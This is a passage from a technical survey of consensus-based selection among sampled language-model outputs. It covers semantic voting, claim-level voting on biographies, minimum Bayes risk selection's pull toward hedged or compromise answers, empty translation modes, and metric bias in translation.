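Here θ is the angle between the two groups and ρ is a number up to 1 that measures how tightly each group clusters. The guarantee applies only if Δ is positive, which requires k to be more than half of N. **The correct meaning must therefore have a majority of the samples, even though no single wording needs one.**

The guarantee is also weak for small numbers of samples. When six out of ten answers are correct and the embeddings are ideal and at right angles, the formula guarantees a success rate of only about 10%, though the method would always succeed in that case. Guaranteeing 95% at the same 60–40 split takes about 300 samples.

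When answers fall into more than two groups, a group doesn't always need a majority to be selected. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only the first seven answers to the physics question, three were correct and four were wrong. The four wrong answers had three different meanings, and the correct group was still closest to the average.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that, as the number of samples grows, the probability of selecting the correct answer approaches 1 whatever share of the samples is correct. The proof doesn't support this. It shows that the average of the samples approaches the centre of the model's own distribution, then treats the answer nearest to that centre as correct, which nothing in the assumptions justifies. If the model outputs March 60% of the time and May 40%, with the embeddings at right angles, more samples only make the average more reliably closer to March,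 even if May is correct. The paper's own two-group analysis also shows that the method follows the majority when the majority is wrong.

#### Whole responses or final answers?

Nguyen and colleagues got worse results when they embedded whole responses instead of final answers, and they attribute this to shared reasoning text that makes the responses look alike. But Ontalvilla and colleagues achieved their large gains in mathematics with whole responses. The embedding model could explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues used a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by default cuts off text after 256 word pieces, so it may have dropped the final answers of long solutions. Ontalvilla and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters.

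### When grouping merges different answers

Grouping can also go wrong in the opposite way, by treating two different answers as the same. Answers that differ only in a date, a number or the word "not" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings are often close. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" may be closer to "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" than to a correct paraphrase in unfamiliar words.

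A similarity threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose the similarities to "12 May 1932" are 0.95 for "May 12, 1932", 0.88 for "12 March 1932" and 0.82 for "the twelfth of May 1932", and no other pair scores above 0.88. Luo and colleagues' single-pass rule, with one vote per answer, would then produce these groups:

| Threshold | Votes in each group | Date returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | March 4; wordings of May 3, 2 and 1 | 12 March |
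| 0.90 | two wordings of May 5; March 4; third wording of May 1 | 12 May |
| 0.85 | two wordings of May and March 9; third wording of May 1 | whichever came first |
| 0.80 | everything 10 | whichever came first |

No threshold groups the answers correctly, because the wrong date is closer to the first wording than the third wording is. At 0.90 the program still picks the right answer, since it recovers enough of the split votes. At 0.80 it would report 100% agreement even though the samples give different months, which would badly mislead anyone using that rate as a measure of confidence.

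Luo and colleagues tried three thresholds on nine combinations of model and benchmark. Average accuracy was 41.3% at a threshold of 0.7, 42.8% at 0.8 and 42.0% at 0.9. The middle value was best and the loosest was worst in all nine combinations, which fits the idea that both errors matter. But the answers in these tests were numbers or yes-or-no judgments, which a program could have matched exactly. Luo and colleagues also don't report how many groups mixed different answers.

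Some of these mistakes are easy to prevent. A program can extract dates, numbers and negations and require them to match before it compares the rest of the wording. Checking entailment in both directions should also keep answers with March separate from answers with May, as long as the entailment model detects the difference.

### Voting on parts of a long answer

Two biographies of the same person rarely mean exactly the same thing, even if they agree on most facts, so grouping whole texts by meaning could put each one in its own group. A program can instead vote on individual claims by having a language model split every response into claims, count how many responses make each one, and write a new text from the claims with enough support.

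Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, do this with shared passages, which takes less work from the language model. Their method builds what they call a consensus graph:

1. An alignment algorithm from biology, designed to compare protein sequences, finds stretches of words that occur in the same order in every response.
2. Between these shared stretches, GPT-4.1-mini compares the passages that differ and groups those with the same meaning.
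3. The program keeps every passage that appears in at least a chosen share of the responses, and joins the passages in order.
4. GPT-4.1-mini corrects the grammar, or declines to answer if only fragments are left.

On 25 biographies, this used an average of 13,392 tokens from the helper model per person, compared with 76,220 for a method that splits every response into claims. The two had similar precision.

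Ghosh and colleagues then had Qwen2.5-72B write five biographies of each of 100 people. An average sample contained 19.2 true facts and 8.5 false ones. MBR selection with BERTScore did little better, with 19.5 true and 8.0 false. Keeping passages found in at least two of the five samples gave 20.8 true facts and 6.0 false ones. The combined text can contain more true facts than a typical sample because it collects them from several. Requiring three of the five cut the false facts to 3.0, but it also cut the true ones to 17.5 and produced no biography for 15% of the people.

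#### Do rare true claims survive?

A claim that only one sample makes disappears as soon as the threshold requires two, whether it is true or not. Ghosh and colleagues varied the threshold with ten samples for each of 25 people. Multiplying their averages by the number of biographies written gives these totals:

| Share of samples required | True facts | False facts | Biographies written |
|---|---|---|---|
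| 10% | 520 | 759 | 25 |
| 20% | 418 | 363 | 25 |
| 30% | 291 | 101 | 21 |
| 50% | 237 | 44 | 20 |
| 70% | 182 | 33 | 19 |

Requiring a claim to appear in at least two samples instead of one removed 102 true claims and 396 false ones, so roughly one in five of the claims that appeared in only one sample were true. This is an estimate, because GPT-4.1-mini also removes repetition from the final text. The same calculation gives 28% at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.9. Requiring a claim to appear in at least half of the samples removed 94% of the false claims but also more than half of the true ones, partly because the program declined to write about five people.

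The best threshold depends on how well the model knows the subject. For famous people, Ghosh and colleagues found that the loosest threshold added many true facts and hardly any false ones, because the samples mostly differed in which true facts they mentioned. For obscure people, samples more often differed because the model had made things up, so a strict threshold worked better. They measured fame by visits to a person's Wikipedia page, which a program could look up in advance.

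No threshold can remove a false claim while keeping a true one that appears in fewer samples. In five sampled biographies of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko, the birth dates were all different and all wrong, so voting would remove them. Three biographies correctly included his move to Tottenham Hotspur in 2008, but four included the false claim that he began in Spartak Moscow's youth academy. Requiring a claim to appear in four of the five biographies would keep the false claim and delete the true date.

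Thresholds of half or less can also let contradictory claims through. If two of five samples give one birthplace and two give another, both birthplaces pass a threshold of 30%, and the helper model has to detect the conflict when it edits the text.

The way the method merges passages can also inflate the vote for a detail. Ghosh and colleagues instruct GPT-4.1-mini to treat two passages as equivalent if one contains only part of the information in the other, and the program keeps the longest version. If one sample says "born in 1981" and another says "born in 1981 in Omsk", the longer passage represents both, so the birthplace appears to have two votes although only one sample mentioned it. Requiring entailment in both directions would prevent this but would again divide the votes for the year.

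#### When the parts depend on one another

Facts in a biography are mostly independent, so a program can combine them freely. But a step in a mathematical solution may depend on the steps around it, so combining popular passages could mix two incompatible approaches. For mathematics, Ghosh and colleagues therefore use the graph to find where the solutions diverge. The model checks the partial solutions at those points, discards those it labels faulty, and writes a new solution from the rest.

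With five samples on the MATH benchmark, this raised accuracy from 68% under majority voting to 70% for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 59% to 65% for Llama-3.3-70B. On AIME 2024, Qwen stayed at 20% and Llama rose from 23% to 27%, a difference of about one question.

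## Why does minimum Bayes risk selection favour compromise and hedged texts?

The most probable sequence can differ greatly from a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. The number of heads will fall between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, and it will almost certainly never be 100.

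Long texts behave similarly. An informative reply has a huge number of possible wordings, each with a tiny probability, while a short stock phrase has far fewer variants. Borgeaud and Emerson (2019) point out in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* that the most probable reply in a dialogue can be "I don't know" even when long, informative replies together have most of the probability.

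MBR selection avoids the worst of these texts because they resemble few of the other samples. But it gives credit for partial similarity, so it can favour a text that lies between two kinds of answer over a good example of either.

### Empty translations and other degenerate modes

Beam search only approximates the most probable output of a neural translation system, so for years nobody knew what that output was. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute it exactly. Adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

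Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search with ten candidates. Beam search did better because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and they concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". Even when they required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still less than half as long.

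Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argued in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model could have a useless mode. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, but a share ε of the training examples is split evenly among ten bad texts. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰, and each bad text has a probability of ε/10. Unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, a bad text is the mode. If one example in a trillion is bad, a model that learns the distribution perfectly will have a bad mode but will produce a bad sample only once in a trillion tries. With only 20 good texts instead of 2¹⁰⁰, up to a third of the examples could be bad before a bad text became the mode.

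Their experiments fit this explanation. They searched for the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a small model of that year, on 1,000 prompts and found that 70.7% were empty. The rates were 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. Most prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, while Alpaca's and Guanaco's empty modes mostly came from open-ended prompts. With a translation model, longer sentences had empty modes more often, although the probability of an empty translation fell with length. The probability of each good translation presumably fell much faster.

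Training also affects how often the mode is empty. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that empty modes nearly disappeared when translation models were trained with extra machine-made pairs and without label smoothing (a technique that reserves some probability for every token). But the models still ranked their most probable candidates no better than chance, so the mode remained a poor choice.

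Low probability can't be the whole reason why modes are bad, although Eikema and Aziz called the mode "essentially arbitrary" because it has so little of the total probability. For fixed lengths up to 12 tokens, Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translation of each length was nearly always fluent if the length allowed a full sentence. Where the overall mode was empty, these fluent translations were even less probable than the empty one.

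MBR selection works whichever side of this dispute is right. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence and found an empty translation among them for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair. In those cases, it appeared 1.2 times on average. If the other samples also appear once each, the empty translation gets as many votes as any of them. But it shares no words with them, so its average similarity to them is very low and MBR selection rejects it.

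### How a hedge can win with two votes in ten

Now suppose a model writes ten replies to a question. Four recommend option A, four recommend option B, and two say "A or B". The similarity score is 0.9 for two replies of the same kind, 0.3 for an A reply and a B reply, and 0.65 for a hedge and either of the others. Leaving out each reply's comparison with itself, the average similarities are

A (or B): (3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.65) / 9 = 0.58

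"A or B": (1 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.65) / 9 = 0.68

Minimum Bayes risk selection chooses the hedged text, although a vote would have ranked it last, because it is fairly similar to all the other candidates. It is the closest match only for the other hedged text.

The hedge doesn't even need two samples. If hedges are very rare and the larger of the two main groups has a share a of the samples, a reply from that group scores about 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a), while a hedge scores about 0.65. More generally, let w be the similarity within a group, c the similarity between the two groups, and m the similarity of the hedge to either. The hedge wins when

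a < (m − c) / (w − c)

which is 0.35 / 0.6, or about 58%, with these numbers. One hedge among 500 A replies and 500 B replies would win by 0.65 to 0.60. If 70% of the replies recommended A, an A reply would win.

Drawing more samples can therefore make a hedge more likely to win. If the model writes a hedge 1% of the time and otherwise splits evenly between A and B, a single hedge among the samples is usually enough for a hedge to be selected. Ten samples include at least one hedge about 10% of the time, and 200 samples do about 87% of the time.

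Borgeaud and Emerson compare this kind of selection to range voting, in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest total wins. Range voting avoids vote splitting, but it can elect a compromise that few voters would have put first.

How far the winner moves towards the middle depends on how the score falls with distance. Borgeaud and Emerson note that, for numbers, a score falling with the square of the distance selects the mean, and one falling in proportion to the distance selects the median. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, illustrate the problem with a distribution with two separate peaks. Under the squared score, the best point is the mean, which lies between the peaks, where samples are rare. A program that must choose one of the samples then picks one from the edge of a peak. With a score that drops quickly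 and then levels off near zero, the best point is at the top of the larger peak, because moving slightly closer to the other peak gains almost nothing.

MBR selection can return a hedge only if one of the model's samples is a hedge. Tomov and colleagues remove this restriction by computing a best response that need not match any sample, and their method beat ordinary MBR selection in their tests. But if the samples form two distant groups, the computed response could lie between them, where there are no samples.

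### Leaving out the disputed detail

A less specific text can also be a compromise. "A car" partly matches both "a red car" and "a blue car", which contradict each other. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) described this in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*. To caption a new photograph, their program found similar photographs in a training set, collected the five captions people had written for each, and returned the caption with the highest average similarity to the rest.

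Devlin and colleagues expected the chosen caption to be generic when the photographs differed and specific when they were alike. They described this as a trade-off between risk and reward, since "a red car" is better than "a car" if the car is red but much worse if it is blue. They didn't measure how specific the chosen captions were.

Devlin and colleagues found that the program worked better when it scored each caption against only the captions most similar to it. With 90 photographs, and so 450 captions, the best results came from using the nearest 125. They attributed this to ignoring outliers, but the same change can also stop a compromise from winning. In the example with ten replies, if we score each reply against only its three nearest neighbours, an A reply scores 0.90 and a hedge scores 0.73.

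### Testing the pull to the middle on 3,000 sets of responses

Eikema and colleagues tested whether MBR selection chooses good examples of their kind when the samples are of several kinds. They built 3,000 sets of responses with the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, using 1,000 contexts for each of three sorts of variation:

- In dialogues, a reply could inform, ask a question, direct the other person or make a commitment.
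- In other dialogues, a reply could express one of six emotions, such as anger or sadness.
- For written instructions, a response could be a single sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table.

The model generated 25 responses of each kind, for a total of 100 or 150 per set and 350,000 overall. Eikema and colleagues then treated each set as if it were a random sample from one model whose responses varied among those kinds.

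Their main measure is cluster optimality. The program selects a response from the whole set, then selects again using only the responses of the same kind as the winner. If the same response wins again, the choice is cluster-optimal. This happened 36.3% of the time with BERTScore as the utility function and 48.3% with BLEURT. Both rates are far above the 4% expected from picking at random among the 25 responses of each kind, but in more than half of the cases, responses of other kinds changed which response won. The full rankings changed even more. The average rank correlation between the order of a kind's responses in the whole set and their order when ranked alone was only 0.08 for BERTScore and 0.14 for BLEURT.

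In one of their examples, a wife has to reply to her husband's complaint that her relatives have come to stay without warning. When the candidates were all angry replies, the winner called the visit "totally disrespectful" and ended with "I'm furious!" When replies expressing the other five emotions were included, the winner was a milder angry reply that began "I'm actually really frustrated by this". The milder reply is probably more similar to the sad and fearful replies than the furious one is.

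Cluster optimality doesn't measure hedging directly. The model wrote each response to a single specification, so few of them would have been real mixtures of two kinds. A choice can also fail to be cluster-optimal without being any worse. When the model was asked for the prime factors of 22 in one sentence, the overall winner and the cluster-optimal response both gave 2 × 11, and the overall winner only added that 22 isn't prime. The equal group sizes also favour compromises, which do best when no group dominates, whereas a real model may strongly prefer one kind of response.

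Eikema and colleagues give a clearer example of compromise. A customer complains that a new router drops its connection every hour, and the model is instructed to reply with either repair steps or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Of the six replies they show, two give steps, three are emails, and one gives a few steps followed by a line to send to the shop. MBR selection with BLEURT picks the mixed reply, the only one of the six that breaks the instruction.

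### Three ways to keep the groups apart

Eikema and colleagues propose three changes to the utility function. The simplest is a cut-off, which counts any similarity below a threshold as zero. It can reverse the result in the example with ten replies, but only if the threshold is in the right place:

| Reply | No cut-off | Below 0.6 counts as zero | Below 0.7 counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | 0.58 | 0.44 | **0.30** |
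| "A or B" | **0.68** | **0.68** | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.7 removes the hedge's partial similarity to A and B, so the hedge loses. A threshold of 0.6 increases the hedge's lead, because it removes the similarity between A and B but doesn't change the hedge's score. The right threshold also depends on the utility function. Eikema and colleagues chose 0.918 for BERTScore and 0.512 for BLEURT after trying 50 values for each.

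Clustering is more explicit. It turns the responses into embeddings, divides them into up to six groups, and applies MBR selection only within the largest. If the groups aren't distinct enough, it treats all the responses as one group. Eikema and colleagues trained the embeddings to place responses of the same kind close together.

Their third method uses the same embeddings without dividing the responses. It multiplies each similarity score by how close the two responses are in kind. Suppose this closeness is 1 within a group, 0.1 between A and B, and 0.4 between the hedge and either of them. A response from A then averages 0.37 and the hedge 0.33, so A wins. If the 0.4 were 0.5, the hedge would still win narrowly. In their tests, setting low closeness values to zero improved the results considerably.

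They set the thresholds and trained the embeddings on 900 contexts of each sort and tested the methods on the other 100. Cluster optimality rose as follows:

| Method | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MBR selection | 36% | 48% |
| Cut-off | 48% | 54% |
| Clustering | 74% | 76% |
| Structure embeddings | 75% | 78% |

The two methods with trained embeddings did best, but they had learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of response that appeared in the test.

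### Do the remedies improve real responses?

Eikema and colleagues then applied the methods, without further training, to AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two sets of ordinary instructions. OLMo 2 wrote 30 responses to each prompt, and BERTScore was the utility function. A judge model called Prometheus compared each selected response with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on AlpacaEval and with one from GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The table shows how often it preferred the selected response:

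| Benchmark | Plain MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | **97.0%** | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | **90.0%** | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, two turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | **74.4%** |

The cut-off produced the largest gain, 13.7 percentage points on single-turn MT-Bench. Eikema and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent, but three of the nine results were slightly below plain MBR selection. Clustering was the only method that beat plain MBR selection in all three tests, by 0.5 to 3.7 points.

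MT-Bench has 80 questions, so the 13.7 points amount to 11 of them. The two-turn figure, which averages the win rates on the first and second turns, also makes the gain look less certain. If the first-turn results matched those of the single-turn test, the cut-off won only 50% of the second turns, compared with about 66% for plain MBR selection. The cut-off would then have improved answers to the opening question but worsened answers to the follow-up.

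It isn't clear that the gains came from avoiding compromises. If they did, the methods should have helped most on prompts where the responses varied most in kind, but Eikema and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind. The cut-off also did the least for cluster optimality but produced the largest gain on MT-Bench, so a better score on the constructed sets doesn't predict better responses. There is also reason to doubt the judge, Prometheus, which preferred OLMo 2's responses to those of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, on about three quarters of the questions. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour longer or more elaborate answers.

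*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) also groups the responses before choosing a central one, but without training embeddings. It measures how many words and short phrases each pair of responses shares, splits the responses into two groups with as little similarity between them as possible, and keeps the larger group. It repeats this until no clean split remains, then returns the response with the highest total similarity to the rest of its group. With 16 responses from a Qwen model, this method solved 75.6% of a set of programming tasks, compared with an average of 69.9% for a single response. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0%.

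Choi and Li's main comparison doesn't include plain MBR selection, so these gains don't show that grouping improves on it. Grouping also doesn't guarantee a coherent text. In one news summary that Choi and Li present as a good choice, life began 3.8 billion years ago but evolved into complex forms 4 billion years ago.

### How often does MBR selection hedge?

Few studies directly measure whether MBR selection favours hedged texts. Eikema and colleagues don't count how often it returns a response that offers two answers, and neither do Choi and Li. A direct test would compare the share of hedged responses among a model's samples with their share among the selected texts. Two other studies provide indirect evidence.

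Borgeaud and Emerson captioned about 40,500 photographs with an image-captioning model and measured how varied the captions were. Each method chose from 100 candidates produced by beam search. Choosing the most probable caption gave 4,150 different captions for the whole set, while MBR selection with BLEU gave 6,763. However, the MBR captions used slightly fewer different words (570 against 605) and were only a little longer, averaging 9.3 words instead of 9.1. Captions written by people averaged 10.6. MBR selection therefore repeated captions less often, but its captions weren't clearly more specific. Other similarity scores produced longer and more varied captions from the same candidates, so the choice of score matters as well as the averaging.

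Ghosh and colleagues gave three models prompts that the models should have declined to answer. Some rested on a false assumption, and others asked for references to support an incorrect claim. In six combinations of model and task, the answer rate under MBR selection over five samples differed from that of an average sample by at most four percentage points, and not always in the same direction. The pull towards the middle therefore doesn't amount to general caution. Refusals have little in common with attempted answers, so they are more likely to form their own group than to lie between other groups.

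### When is a hedge the better answer?

Eikema and colleagues accept that a choice between two groups can be appropriate, for instance when the model itself sometimes writes that the answer could be either A or B. Whether it is depends on what the reader gains from it. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the reader, a wrong one is worth 0, and "A or B" is worth v. If A is correct with probability p and is the likelier of the two, recommending A is worth p on average. The hedge is better when

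p < v

MBR selection follows a rule of the same form. In the example with ten replies, a rare hedge wins when the larger group has less than 58% of the samples. MBR selection is in effect using the group's share of the samples as p and 0.58 as v. If both values are right, the hedge is the best choice.

But v comes from a similarity score, which doesn't measure what the reader needs. Saying that a train leaves from platform 4 or 5 is very useful to a traveller, who can go and look, but useless to a booking program that needs one platform number. In the router example, the prompt asked for exactly one format, so a mixture had little value, but its BLEURT score still counted its resemblance to both.

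The router example also differs from real uncertainty, because repair steps and an email could both have been good replies. Mixing samples that differ only in form or approach gives the reader nothing useful, but a hedge is useful when samples disagree about a fact, because the reader learns that the model is unsure. The similarity score can be the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which kind of disagreement a task is likely to produce. The group's share can also be a poor estimate of p, since a model may give a wrong answer in most of its samples.

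Adding detail has risks of its own. Borgeaud and Emerson asked people to compare 500 captions, chosen using a score that rewards extra content, to the most probable captions from beam search. People preferred the more detailed caption 106 times and the other one 73 times. But when they judged one caption much better, they preferred the detailed one only 27 times and the other one 40 times. This reversal could be chance, but it fits Borgeaud and Emerson's explanation that a wrong detail can make a caption much worse.

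Selecting from the largest group avoids a useless mixture, but it can hide a real disagreement. Suppose four of ten replies recommend A and four recommend B. A program that groups them must break the tie, and the reader gets a confident recommendation that only four of the ten samples support. The program could instead return the best A reply and note that just as many samples recommended B. The reader would then get a clear answer and the warning that a hedged reply would have included.

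## Which details are lost through the choice of similarity measure?

Minimum Bayes risk selection compares texts only through its utility function. If that function barely changes when a detail differs, agreement among the samples does little to protect the detail. Suppose a source sentence says a musician left a band in 1970, and of ten sampled translations, eight give that year and two give 1980. If a mismatched year lowers similarity by d, a translation with 1970 loses 0.2d on average and one with 1980 loses 0.8d, so the correct year gives a lead of 0.6d. That lead is 0.12 when d = 0.2 but only 0.012 when d = 0.02, and a translation with the wrong year can then win on slightly more typical wording.

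The similarity measure can also make a feature more common in the selected texts than in the samples. If it slightly favours brevity, for example, that preference can decide between candidates that are otherwise about equal.

### Length and word choice

In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Müller and Sennrich looked for such effects in translation. They trained models for several language pairs, sampled up to 100 translations per sentence, and chose among them with ten utility functions, each a version of BLEU, METEOR or chrF.

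chrF measures overlap in short sequences of characters. Precision, P, is the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the other text, and recall, R, is the share of the other text's sequences that occur in the candidate. The score combines them as

chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a larger β gives recall more weight. A candidate that contains only half of the other text has P = 1 and R = 0.5, while one that contains all of it plus as much again has P = 0.5 and R = 1. With β = 2, the short candidate scores 0.56 and the long one 0.83. With β = 0.5, the two scores swap.

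The selected translations differed in length accordingly. These are average lengths in tokens:

| | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Single sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, adjusted for length | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 | 8.18 | 19.55 |
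| MBR with METEOR | 12.23 | 15.29 | 8.26 | 20.38 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |

Changing β alone moved the average length of German-to-French translations from 11% below the human length to 3% above it. The effect was much weaker from Belarusian to Russian, where every method produced translations that were slightly too short. Müller and Sennrich also tried to balance precision and recall by scoring each pair of texts in both directions and taking the harmonic mean, but the selected translations were still shorter than the human ones.

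MBR selection also changed word choice. Single samples contained common and rare words about as often as the training data did. Beam search overused common words and underused rare ones, and MBR selection did the same to a lesser degree. Müller and Sennrich explain that their utility functions compare surface forms, and a rare word in one sample seldom matches a word in the others. MBR selection still produced better translations than single samples, which ranked last in quality.

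### The same rule removes rare words and rare failures

Müller and Sennrich also tested MBR selection with bad training data, replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the translations with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% were copies, beam search copied the source around half of the time, while MBR selection did so less than 10% of the time. With 5% to 25% copies, MBR selection was far better overall, scoring more than 10 BLEU points higher when translating from Arabic to German. They acknowledge that the test is artificial, because developers can easily remove copies from a data set.

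Like an empty translation, a copy of the source sentence can be the mode because it has only one form, so beam search tends to pick it. Suppose that 100 samples contain 10 copies and 90 different translations, that a copy has a similarity of 0.05 to any translation, and that two translations have a similarity of 0.5. The average similarity to the samples is then about 0.15 for a copy and 0.46 for a translation. A vote among whole texts would return the copy, but MBR would select a translation unless copies made up almost a third of the samples.

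MBR selection also reduced hallucinations, which here means fluent translations unrelated to the source. Müller and Sennrich trained a German-to-English model on medical text and tested it on laws, the Koran, film subtitles, and software manuals and other computing text. MBR selection returned fewer hallucinations than beam search or single samples, and its chrF scores were better than beam search's in two of these four unfamiliar domains. On familiar kinds of text, it approached beam search but didn't beat it.

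Consensus selection removes hallucinations and rare words for the same reason: their low similarity to the other samples. A hallucination overlaps with the other samples almost nowhere, whereas a rare word in an ordinary sentence loses overlap only at that point. Suppose a sentence has ten words, and 5 of 100 samples use a rare word for one of them. If each word counts for a tenth of the score, the rare word lowers the score by 0.09 compared with the usual one, whether it is a mistake or the exact technical term. A sample containing it can still win if the rest of its wording is typical enough.

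### Numbers and names

BLEU penalises a synonym as heavily as a word with the opposite meaning. Neural utility functions such as COMET are better at distinguishing the two, so using one could preserve a rare but accurate word. However, a function that gives little weight to differences in wording may also miss important differences.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found that MBR selection with COMET as the utility function sometimes got numbers and names wrong. They translated about 1,000 news sentences in each direction between English and German, using 100 samples per sentence. MBR selection returned "Green left the band in 1980", although the year in the source was 1970, and changed the name of Algeria's president from Tebboune to "Tebboene". In several such cases, most of the samples had the right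 number or name.

They then counted how often this happened. A program measured how well the numbers in each translation matched the source and how well the personal names matched a human translation, and the researchers checked the number mismatches by hand. The match columns show scores into English and into German, in percent:

| Method | Wrong numbers | Number match | Name match |
|---|---|---|---|
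| Beam search | not checked | 95.9 / 95.7 | 71.6 / 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 / 91.4 | 65.1 / 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 / 93.4 | 67.6 / 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 90.3 / 89.1 | 65.3 / 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 82.4 / 77.1 | 58.2 / 53.3 |

The name scores look low partly because valid translations can differ. A second human translation matched the first on only 74% to 78% of names. COMET is clearly weak with numbers both into German and into English. With names, its 2020 version did much worse than the older measures into German but about as well as BLEU into English. Even BLEU and chrF++ did worse than beam search, so some of the loss comes from choosing among random samples.

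To measure COMET's sensitivity, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one item in each of a set of human translations and recalculated the average similarity to the 100 samples. Replacing a noun with another lowered the 2020 version's score by about 0.33. Replacing an entire number lowered it by about 0.05, and changing one digit in a translation into German lowered it by 0.011. A second correct human translation scored, on average, 0.111 higher or lower than the first, so an ordinary difference in phrasing could easily outweigh a wrong number.

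They also tried to correct the weakness by retraining the 2020 version with about 61,000 extra examples in which they had altered a number or name and lowered the score. This improved all four match scores. The retrained version scored between BLEU and chrF++ on numbers and names when translating into English, but still scored below both metrics when translating into German. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, and that a little extra training can't easily change this.

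### When the metric improves but readers see no gain

Researchers usually evaluate translation systems with the same kinds of metrics they use as utility functions to select translations. If they use COMET for both, the score will rise even if readers see no improvement.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared metric scores with human ratings. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many different metrics. On average across all languages, selecting with MetricX, a neural metric that estimates errors, cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66 compared with taking the most probable token at each step. The score from XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but chrF worsened from 57.2 to 50.3.

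Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selection with a single metric did not generally improve on the most-probable-token translations and sometimes made them significantly worse, as with MetricX from Chinese to English. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that evaluating with a different neural metric doesn't solve the problem, since related metrics overrate the same translations.

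In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies, in Chinese, "not yet". MBR selection with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller says the item isn't in stock yet, which sounds natural but changes the meaning. Kovacs and colleagues found that single-metric selection generally improved fluency in widely spoken languages but reduced accuracy for most language pairs. In Chinese user reviews translated into English, MetricX lowered the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per passage but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Accuracy improved in some cases, such as English user reviews translated into German.

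Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency and style, and that newer models are already fluent enough to leave little room for improvement.

#### Combining metrics

Kovacs and colleagues got better results by combining metrics. Their best method ranks the 128 candidates separately with each metric and picks the one with the best average rank. A candidate ranked 1st, 40th and 50th by three metrics would lose to one ranked 5th, 8th and 10th. So a translation that exploits a weakness in one metric must also rank well on the others to be picked.

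The best combination included neural metrics and older ones that count overlapping words or characters. Raters found its translations significantly better than the most-probable-token translations, and the combination was the best method for five of the six language pairs. On the Chinese reviews, its penalties were 0.34 for fluency and 1.35 for accuracy, so it kept some of the gain in fluency and avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

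Combining metrics should help less if they share a weakness. For example, all the metrics in a combination may react only weakly to a changed digit. The human ratings also contain noise, because only one person rated each passage. In the shipping example, the rater gave five penalty points for accuracy to a translation with "not yet ready" and none to another with "not ready yet".

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) shows why an average score can hide the problem. Using COMET to select English-to-Chinese translations raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. In ordinary comparisons between systems, a gain of over one COMET point would suggest that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But after selection with COMET, the two metrics moved in opposite directions on about a third of the sentences, usually with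 COMET rising and chrF falling. COMET scores also rose relative to human ratings. Pombal and colleagues propose using other metrics' scores to estimate what the COMET score would have been without this selection, which makes the evaluation more accurate but doesn't change which translation the reader gets.
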